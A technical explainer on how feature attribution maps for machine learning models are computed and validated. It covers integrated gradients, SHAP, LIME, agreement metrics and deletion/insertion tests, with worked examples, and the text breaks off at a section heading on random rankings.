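# Validating feature attribution maps with perturbation tests and causal mediation benchmarks

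## What an attribution map says and what a test of it can show

A feature attribution map gives each feature of an input a score that describes how much it contributed to one output of a machine learning model. The features are usually pixels or patches of an image, or tokens (words and pieces of words) in a text. People mostly view the scores as a heat map over the input. A doctor might use the map to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis, and a developer might use it to find out why the model got a case wrong.

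Dozens of methods produce such maps, and two methods often disagree about the same model and input. Researchers have no known correct map to check them against, so they test maps indirectly. They remove the features that a map ranks highest and see how the output changes, intervene on the model's internal components, compare maps with one another, or build models whose mechanism they know in advance. These tests address different claims, and a map can do well on one and badly on another.

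### How the main methods compute a map

The output $f(x)$ is a single number, such as a classifier's score for "dog", and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the features. Gradient-based attribution starts from the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. In the simplest version, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score at the given image, which takes one backward pass. A pixel gets a high score if a small change to it would change the output a lot.

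Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that this is a first-order estimate of the effect on the output of setting the feature to zero. The estimate extends the local slope in a straight line to zero, regardless of the function's shape in between.

Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature case, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input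 $x'$ to the actual input and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at about 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works from a layer inside an image network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and gave each one a weight $\alpha_k$, the average over its $Z$ cells of the gradient of the class score. The map is the weighted sum with its negative values set to zero:

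$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is coarse. For the VGG and AlexNet classifiers, it has only 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges to fit the image.

Other methods need no derivatives. Occlusion covers part of the input and records the change in the model's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across images and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the classifier's top label changed to "tennis ball".

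LIME hides many randomly chosen features at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random subsets of the patches, and run the model on each altered image. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. A patch's score is its coefficient in that formula.

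SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival. For a set $N$ of $n$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

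where $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP takes $v(S)$ to be the model's expected output given the features in $S$. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, and practical versions approximate. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if one drops its penalty on complexity and chooses the weights by a particular formula.

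### The reference value

Most of these computations compare the actual input with an alternative. An image network must receive a number at every pixel, so a pixel can't be removed, only replaced with something else, such as black, grey, a blur or the average colour. In text, the replacement may be a mask token or a vector of zeros. This replacement is the reference value, and a claim that a feature is important is incomplete without it.

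*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much an attribution map can depend on the reference input, using the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. With a reference of (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from its reference value. Both maps are correct for the same model and prediction.

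Some methods set the reference implicitly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) observe in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient times input uses a reference of zero. They suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They chose black, the background colour, for images of handwritten digits, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. Black is a worse choice for photographs, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in integrated gradients is then zero for any black pixel. If a classifier recognised black cats by their fur, its map would give the fur no attribution.

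### A four-feature example

A very small model makes these differences easy to calculate:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.5\cdot\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\cdot x_3$$

The model ignores a fourth feature, $x_4$. All four inputs are 1, and the reference is 0 for each. The output is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the reference input, leaving a difference of 0.8 to explain. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant copies, so either one alone brings the middle term to its maximum and the other adds nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with the same redundancy to show how both gradients and one-at-a-time removal can miss features that matter.

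Gradient times input gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of zero because their sum is 2, well past the ceiling, so both derivatives are zero. The derivative for $x_3$ is 0.3. Removing one feature at a time gives the same scores. Setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves the output at 0.9 because $x_2$ alone keeps the middle term at its ceiling, and the same is true of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is removed. Removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.3.

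Integrated gradients moves all four features from 0 to 1 together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, $x_1 + x_2 = 2\alpha$. The derivative for $x_1$ is 0.5 over the first half of the line, where the sum is below the ceiling, and zero over the second half. The average is 0.25, and $x_2$ gets the same. The function has a kink at the halfway point, so the derivative does not exist there, but a single point adds nothing to an integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) treats such kinks in general and shows that, for networks with ReLU and max functions, the scores coincide with those for smooth approximations of the same networks.

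| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Removal of one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |

None of the three contains a mistake. One-at-a-time removal measures how the output changes when one feature is removed and the rest stay, while integrated gradients is one way to divide the 0.8 among the features. Readers go wrong when they confuse the two. A reader who sees (0, 0, 0.3, 0) might wrongly conclude that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as irrelevant as $x_4$. Removing both lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, a bigger fall than removing $x_3$ causes. It is also wrong to read the 0.25 beside $x_1$ as the amount the output would fall without it.

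The match between the top two rows is also partly accidental. If $x_2$ drops to 0.5, gradient times input still assigns zero to $x_1$, but removing $x_1$ now lowers the output by 0.25.

Shapley values with the same reference agree with integrated gradients here. Adding $x_1$ contributes 0.5 in the half of the orders where it comes before $x_2$ and nothing in the other half, for an average of 0.25. The two methods do not always agree, either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a reference of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". LIME could match either row of the table, depending on how it weights combinations of present and absent features. If all sixteen combinations count equally, its coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.25.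 They shrink to zero as the weight concentrates on combinations with at most one feature missing.

The attributions also depend on the reference. Suppose it is 0.5 for every feature, as an average over a dataset might be. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ then starts at the ceiling, and integrated gradients returns (0, 0, 0.15, 0). The redundant pair now gets zero attribution, although the model has not changed.

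### Faithfulness and plausibility

With a three-term formula, anyone can check a map by hand. The habit of judging a real network's map by whether it makes sense confuses two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

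Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject tests that score a map against human annotations, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph. These tests assume that the model ought to use the same features a person would. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have contributed to the classification.

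An attribution map that looks absurd can still be informative, because it can point to features that nobody would have picked as evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

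Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how it reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

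### Three claims and the tests that bear on them

Calling a map "faithful" doesn't specify what it is supposed to be faithful to. People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from a map, and each needs its own evidence.

One conclusion is that the highlighted features control the output. The natural test is to remove features in the order of their scores, or restore them to an empty input in that order, and measure how fast the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. The example model violates it, since the effect of removing $x_1$ depends entirely on whether $x_2$ is still there. Removing features can also leave an image full of grey squares, which may change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues turned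 to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of unnatural inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. Their view seems too pessimistic in general, since controls can separate some of these causes, but a drop in the output alone does not.

A stronger conclusion is that the model uses the features through a particular internal route, which input maps are badly suited to establish. The middle term of the example, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, equals $x_1 + \min(1 - x_1, x_2)$ for all feature values. One network could add the two features and cap the sum. Another could pass $x_1$ through and add $x_2$ only up to the remaining $1 - x_1$, so that the branch handling $x_2$ outputs zero on the example input. The two networks have the same output everywhere, hence the same derivatives, and every row of the table is identical for both. Sundararajan and colleagues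 call this property implementation invariance and require it of any attribution method. The requirement is sensible for dividing credit among inputs, but it means that the map cannot be used to tell which of the two networks produced it. Grad-CAM uses an internal layer and can differ between equivalent networks, but its output is still a set of locations.

In real networks, too, the strongest internal activity may not be what most affects the output. In one of the photographs that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on a car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* likewise distinguish input attribution, which addresses what the model used, from the analysis of internal components needed to find out how the model processed it. Activation patching tests a component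 by copying its activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how much of the input's effect passes through that component.

The last and most modest conclusion is that the map agrees with other explanations. Testing this only requires computing several maps and comparing their scores or rankings. The Bau Lab notes treat high agreement as grounds for more confidence, which is reasonable when the methods have different weaknesses but not when they share one. Gradient times input and one-at-a-time removal agree perfectly on the example model, yet both give zero to a pair of features that together account for 0.5 of the output. Disagreement is just as easy to misread. Sarpong and Commey hold that it reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and a way of removing features. The maps in the example model's table disagree even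 though the model's formula is known.

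## Comparing a map with the maps other methods produce

People who use attribution methods at work routinely compare several maps of the same prediction, which takes little effort. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME score is a coefficient in a fitted formula and a SHAP score is a share of the output. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

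### Measuring agreement

Comparing two maps makes sense only if both explain the same model output. The raw score for "dog" and the probability of "dog" are different outputs, because a feature can raise the probability just by lowering the score for "wolf". The maps should also score features of the same size, which may mean summing pixel scores over each segment of an image before comparing them with scores for whole segments. If both methods use a reference value, they should use the same one.

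Suppose a classifier labels the review "Dull start but wonderful ending" as positive, and two methods give the scores below. The ranks are based on absolute value.

| Word | Map A | Rank in A | Map B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.40 | 2 | 0.15 | 3 |
| start | −0.05 | 5 | −0.02 | 5 |
| but | 0.10 | 4 | 0.30 | 2 |
| wonderful | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| ending | 0.20 | 3 | 0.10 | 4 |

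Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between a feature's two ranks. For $n$ features without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Here the squared rank differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both maps minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In map B, "but" moves above "dull" and "ending", and the other eight pairs keep their order, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$.

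The remaining measures use only the top $k$ features. Krishna and colleagues define four of them, each a count of features divided by $k$. With $k = 3$, the maps share "wonderful" and "dull", so their feature agreement, or top-$k$ overlap, is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. Both are 1/3, because "dull" differs in position and in sign. Signed rank agreement counts only shared features that match in both, and is also 1/3.

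The same two maps therefore score from 0.33 to 0.7, depending on the measure. The choice of $k$ also matters, since their overlap is 1 for $k = 1$, 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 1 again for $k = 4$. The measures also have different chance levels. Two random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but their average top-$k$ overlap is $k/n$. For the top three of five words that is 0.6, so an overlap of 0.67 is very weak evidence that the maps agree.

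Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, propose a measure of agreement among any number of methods. It is the fraction of methods that place a token in their top $k$, averaged over the tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods the result can't fall below 0.5, even if the maps have no top token in common, so it isn't on the same scale as plain overlap. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Kamp and colleagues found that agreement depended on $k$, and that the effect differed between pairs of methods. They then set $k$ separately for each sentence and method, as the number of tokens whose scores were above average and higher than both neighbours'. This raised agreement by only 0.02 for gradient times input and 0.01 for integrated gradients, compared with a fixed $k$ of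 4, the average number of tokens that human annotators marked.

### How much popular methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six methods on tabular, text and image data. Four were LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The other two were KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a LIME-style regression, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

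One of Krishna and colleagues' models was a small network that predicted, from seven features such as age and number of prior crimes, whether the COMPAS software would rate a criminal defendant as high risk. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. The top-$k$ results for this dataset need careful interpretation because they compare the top five of only seven features, for which chance alone gives an average overlap of 0.71.

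For a news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement counts a word only if both maps rank it in the same position, so two maps with the same 11 words would score zero if every word were in a different position. The gradient and gradient times input maps shared 61% of their top words. Krishna and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they read the low scores as disagreement on over 90% of the top features.

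Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs that come already divided into segments. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the segments and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.8977 and a feature agreement of 0.9535. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was only 0.001.

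Feature size probably accounts for much of this contrast. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features, most with scores close to zero, and a rank correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the pixels with large scores. Suppose each pixel's score is a signal that both maps share plus noise that differs between them, and the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the signal. The correlation between the maps is then $1/(1+100)$, or about 0.01. If the signal is constant within segments of 1,000 pixels and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging the scores over each segment divides the noise variance by 1,000 and raises the correlation to $1/(1+0.1)$, or about 0.91. Noise in real maps is not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

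Experiments with grouped pixels support the same conclusion. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024), grouping pixels into small patches made gradient maps much more stable with little loss of fidelity to the model, while very large patches reduced both stability and fidelity. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) warns that very small regions can add noise and recommends reporting results at several sizes.

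Feature size can't be the whole explanation, because Krishna and colleagues changed the methods along with it. LIME and KernelSHAP use nearly the same regression, so we would expect them to agree. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things, and they disagreed strongly even on the seven COMPAS features. The better evidence that feature size matters is that the gradient and SmoothGrad agreed on COMPAS, while Krishna and colleagues report high disagreement among all the gradient methods on pixels, although the model also changed between those two tests. A cleaner experiment would average the integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps over the same segments and recompute the correlation.

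These results are hard to sum up in one number, since Krishna and colleagues' image results alone range from 0.001 to 0.90. Sarpong and Commey write that the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues report no such median.

### Agreement as a measure of quality

People who get conflicting maps often have no principled way to choose. Krishna and colleagues surveyed researchers and engineers, 14 of whom had faced this problem in their own work. Of those 14, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used other measures, such as fidelity to the model.

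Some papers treat agreement with established methods as evidence that an attribution method is faithful. Attention weights are the numbers that control how much a language model draws on each token. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not an explanation, partly because its rankings correlated weakly with those from gradient times input and from removing one token at a time. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

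In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested the rule by applying it to five established methods: LIME, integrated gradients, two SHAP variants and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the network. They ran each method on 500 test examples from each of five text datasets, for an older recurrent network and for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Excluding comparisons between each SHAP variant and the method it builds on, Kendall's $\tau$ averaged 0.43 for the recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On one set of film reviews, the $\tau$ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT, though the two models were about equally accurate.

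Neely and colleagues reject the assumption behind grading methods by agreement, which is that one ideal ranking exists and a method gets worse the less it correlates with that ranking. Grading this way would imply that at most one of the five methods comes close to explaining DistilBERT. A ranking of tokens captures only a narrow part of what a model does, and many different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together make a contradiction, for example, it isn't clear that either should come first. Without a true ranking to compare against, a correlation shows only that two lists are similar. The objection does not apply where researchers have measured one of the rankings, as when they check gradient estimates against activation patching results.

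Rank correlation can also be low for maps that look alike. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), includes a sentence for which nearly every method highlighted "technically", although the average $\tau$ across methods was 0.01. Kendall's $\tau$ counts all pairs equally, and most pairs consist of words of little interest. In a 20-token sentence, 153 of the 190 pairs leave out the top two tokens. Two maps that agreed exactly on those two and ordered the rest at random would have an average $\tau$ of 0.19.

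The follow-up recommends having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. That would test a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

### When a disagreement is informative

Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that most disagreement arises because methods measure different quantities. Some, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how sensitive the output is to a feature. Others measure the feature's contribution relative to zero, to a chosen reference or to the average prediction.

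They tested this by generating data in which the output was the sum of separate effects of 12 features, plus noise. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its attribution and its true effect across 1,000 test inputs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with the feature averages as the reference, did almost as well as the Shapley-based methods, and both groups had consistently high correlations. Attributions from the plain gradient methods correlated only weakly with the true effects. Yet these methods were nearly perfect at telling ten relevant features from ten irrelevant ones when the effects were linear.

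This explains much of the disagreement, but the disagreement can still mislead someone reading a single map. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ averages 2. For the input (1, 2), a reference of zero gives attributions of (1, 2) and a reference at the averages gives (1, 0), so the top feature changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$. Across many inputs, however, the two sets of scores for $x_2$ correlate perfectly because they always differ by 2. Koenen and Wright measured this agreement across inputs, whereas Krishna and colleagues ranked features within one input.

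The simulations also left out correlated features and interactions between features, which *GRANITE* (2026) identifies as sources of disagreement. In one of its examples, the feature $x_4$ contributes exactly $2x_4$ to the output. Replacing removed features with values drawn independently of the remaining features gives a linear attribution, as expected. Drawing values conditional on the remaining features adds a curved component, because $x_4$ is correlated with another feature.

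Sarpong and Commey offer a protocol for finding out why two methods disagree. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output with the same feature size, then compares their references and their ways of removing features. The researcher then estimates each method's approximation error by rerunning it with more computation. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after all these steps.

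In the four-feature model, for example, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 0.25 and gradient times input gives it zero, even though both explain the same output with the same features and a reference of zero. If integrated gradients evaluated the gradient at only five points (0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), it would give $x_1$ a score of 0.2. The four scores would then add up to 0.7 instead of 0.8, a sign that the run needs more points. With enough points, the score for $x_1$ settles at 0.25, which still differs from the zero that gradient times input gives.

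The two methods still differ in path, since one uses the slope at the input and the other averages it along a line from the reference to the input. They agree on any linear model with a reference of zero, so the gap between their maps means that the slope for $x_1$ changes somewhere along that line. Sarpong and Commey's principle therefore seems too strict, because it would attribute the gap to the choice of method and not to the model. A disagreement is informative when the methods differ in only one choice and the reader knows which.

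A single method can also produce maps that disagree when its settings change, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in a study of flood detection from radar images. The paper treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust one map without further checks, and notes that maps that agree can all be wrong.

### What agreeing maps can leave open

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes that last point precise for some of the most popular methods. It covers any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

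The theorem concerns questions about how the output behaves when one feature moves a little way from its current value, such as whether it rises or falls. Someone looks only at the attribution and decides between two candidate behaviours. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the worst-case model with that behaviour. The result is

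$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution beats guessing. The theorem requires references that include values outside the small range, and a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition.

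A case with one feature shows why this happens. Let the feature be 1 and the reference 0. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models, even though raising the feature slightly would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

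This theorem doesn't imply that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey infer that from it. In the models constructed in the proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature concerned the same score, so integrated gradients and SHAP agree, but their scores still don't answer the question.

The result describes the worst case over a whole class of models, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by running the model on 20 copies of each input with that feature shifted. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing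 in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image features were single pixels, so those results may not apply to larger regions.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a feature, so it reliably identifies whether the output is sensitive to that feature when the changes are small enough. In the one-feature case, the gradient is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

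For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and running the model on altered inputs. They analyse a simple test that draws $n$ random values of the feature from a range of width $\delta$ and looks for a change in the output of at least $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, the test raises no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability

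$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs of the model are enough for a detection rate of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels requires roughly 20,000 runs for a rate above 90%. Nobody can test every combination of pixels in a photograph this way. Researchers can still use a map to choose which features to change first, then check from the model's output whether the choice was good.

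## Deleting and inserting features in the order the map gives

A deletion test removes features from the input one by one, from highest score to lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. An insertion test starts from an input with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. If the map ranks the features that control the output highest, the output should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Wojciech Samek and colleagues used this kind of removal to evaluate heat maps, and Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced the pair under the names "deletion" and "insertion" in 2018.

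### Running the test

The tester picks one output, usually the probability of the class that the model predicts for the intact input, and sorts the features by score. If the tester sorts by signed value, features with negative scores, which count against the class, come last. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort tokens by absolute value, so a token with a large negative score is removed early, and its removal may raise the output. Signed sorting seems better for testing the claim that the highlighted features support the prediction.

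Testers usually remove features in groups, because removing one pixel at a time from a photograph would take tens of thousands of runs of the model. Yuan and colleagues divide the tokens into at most 20 groups of about equal size, which takes 21 runs per curve. For images, *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses black, the average colour of the dataset, and a blurred copy of the image as reference values.

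Let $K$ be the number of groups, $x_k^-$ the input without the top $k$ groups, and $x_k^+$ the input with only the top $k$ groups in place. The two scores are the average outputs along the two curves:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_k^-), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_k^+)$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. People call these averages areas under the curve, but they compute them differently. Schinagl and colleagues leave out the starting point, $k=0$, while Yuan and colleagues join the points with straight lines and measure the area below them. The differences are negligible with hundreds of steps, but not with four features. For one ranking of the four-feature model, the deletion score is 0.46 when averaged over all the points, 0.35 without the starting point, and 0.45 when measured as the area under the lines.

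Samek and colleagues report the average fall in the output, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one input and $L$ removal steps,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_k^-)\big]$$

and they average this over a set of images. A high value is good. If removal continues to the last group, AOPC equals $f(x)$ minus the deletion score and contains the same information. If it stops earlier, AOPC covers only the top of the ranking.

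For text, Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined two related scores in 2020 for their ERASER benchmark. Let $r$ be the set of highlighted tokens and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is high when the output falls a long way without the highlighted tokens. Low sufficiency is better, because it means the highlighted tokens alone nearly reproduce the output. Each metric is the distance between $f(x)$ and one point on the deletion or insertion curve. When a map gives token scores rather than a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over several sizes of $r$, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

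### Removing the least relevant features first

Many papers also report a test that removes the lowest-ranked features first. If the map is good, the output should stay high for as long as possible. This test is the insertion test in reverse. Removing the bottom $K-k$ groups leaves only the top $k$ groups, which is $x_k^+$. The model receives the same inputs in the opposite order, so the average output is the same.

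The two scores can differ only if the tester changes something else, such as the reference, the recorded output or the number of steps. Schinagl and colleagues, for instance, record the average probability of the class for insertion and the classifier's accuracy for least-relevant-first removal. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits images into 16 × 16 pixel patches, the ten methods and variants in their comparison still ranked the same on both scores, apart from one tie. Deletion and most-relevant-first accuracy also gave the same ranking as each other, so a method that leads on all four scores has passed about two tests.

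### The curves for the example model

The four-feature model is $f = 0.1 + 0.5\cdot\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\cdot x_3$, with every input equal to 1 and a reference of 0. Integrated gradients puts the features in the order $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$, and the table compares this order with one that starts with $x_1$.

| Test and order | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.46 |
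| Deletion, $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Insertion, $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Insertion, $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.68 |

Starting with $x_1$ gives a better insertion score and a worse deletion score because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant. Deletion begins with every feature present, so removing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ remains, whereas removing $x_3$ immediately lowers the output by 0.3. Insertion begins with every feature absent, so $x_1$ adds the full 0.5 and $x_3$ adds only 0.3. The early part of a deletion curve therefore depends on what a feature adds when nearly all the others are present, and the early part of an insertion curve depends on what it adds when nearly all the others are absent. The lowest possible deletion score is 0.46 and the highest possible insertion score is 0.68, and no ranking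 of these four features achieves both. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the same way. Highlighting $x_3$ alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.5, while highlighting $x_1$ alone gives 0 and 0.3.

Large steps can hide the difference between the two orders. If the tester removes two features at a time, $x_1$ and $x_3$ disappear together in both orders, and the scores are identical.

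How a program breaks ties also affects the scores. Gradient times input leaves $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ tied at zero. A program that breaks ties by position in the input produces the order $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$, and the map gets the same scores as integrated gradients. Breaking ties at random gives average scores of 0.53 for deletion and 0.61 for insertion, both worse than those of integrated gradients.

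Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Magnitude-aligned scoring, which Yuan and colleagues also report, takes account of their size. It rescales the output to between 0 and 1 and compares it at each step with the share of the total attribution still in the input. The tester adds the gap between them to the deletion curve as a penalty and subtracts it from the insertion curve, keeping the values between 0 and 1. Using five-point averages and the same order for both maps, integrated gradients gets 0.51 for deletion and 0.61 for insertion, and gradient times input gets 0.60 for both. Most of the penalty comes from attributing everything to $x_3$.

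### Random rankings

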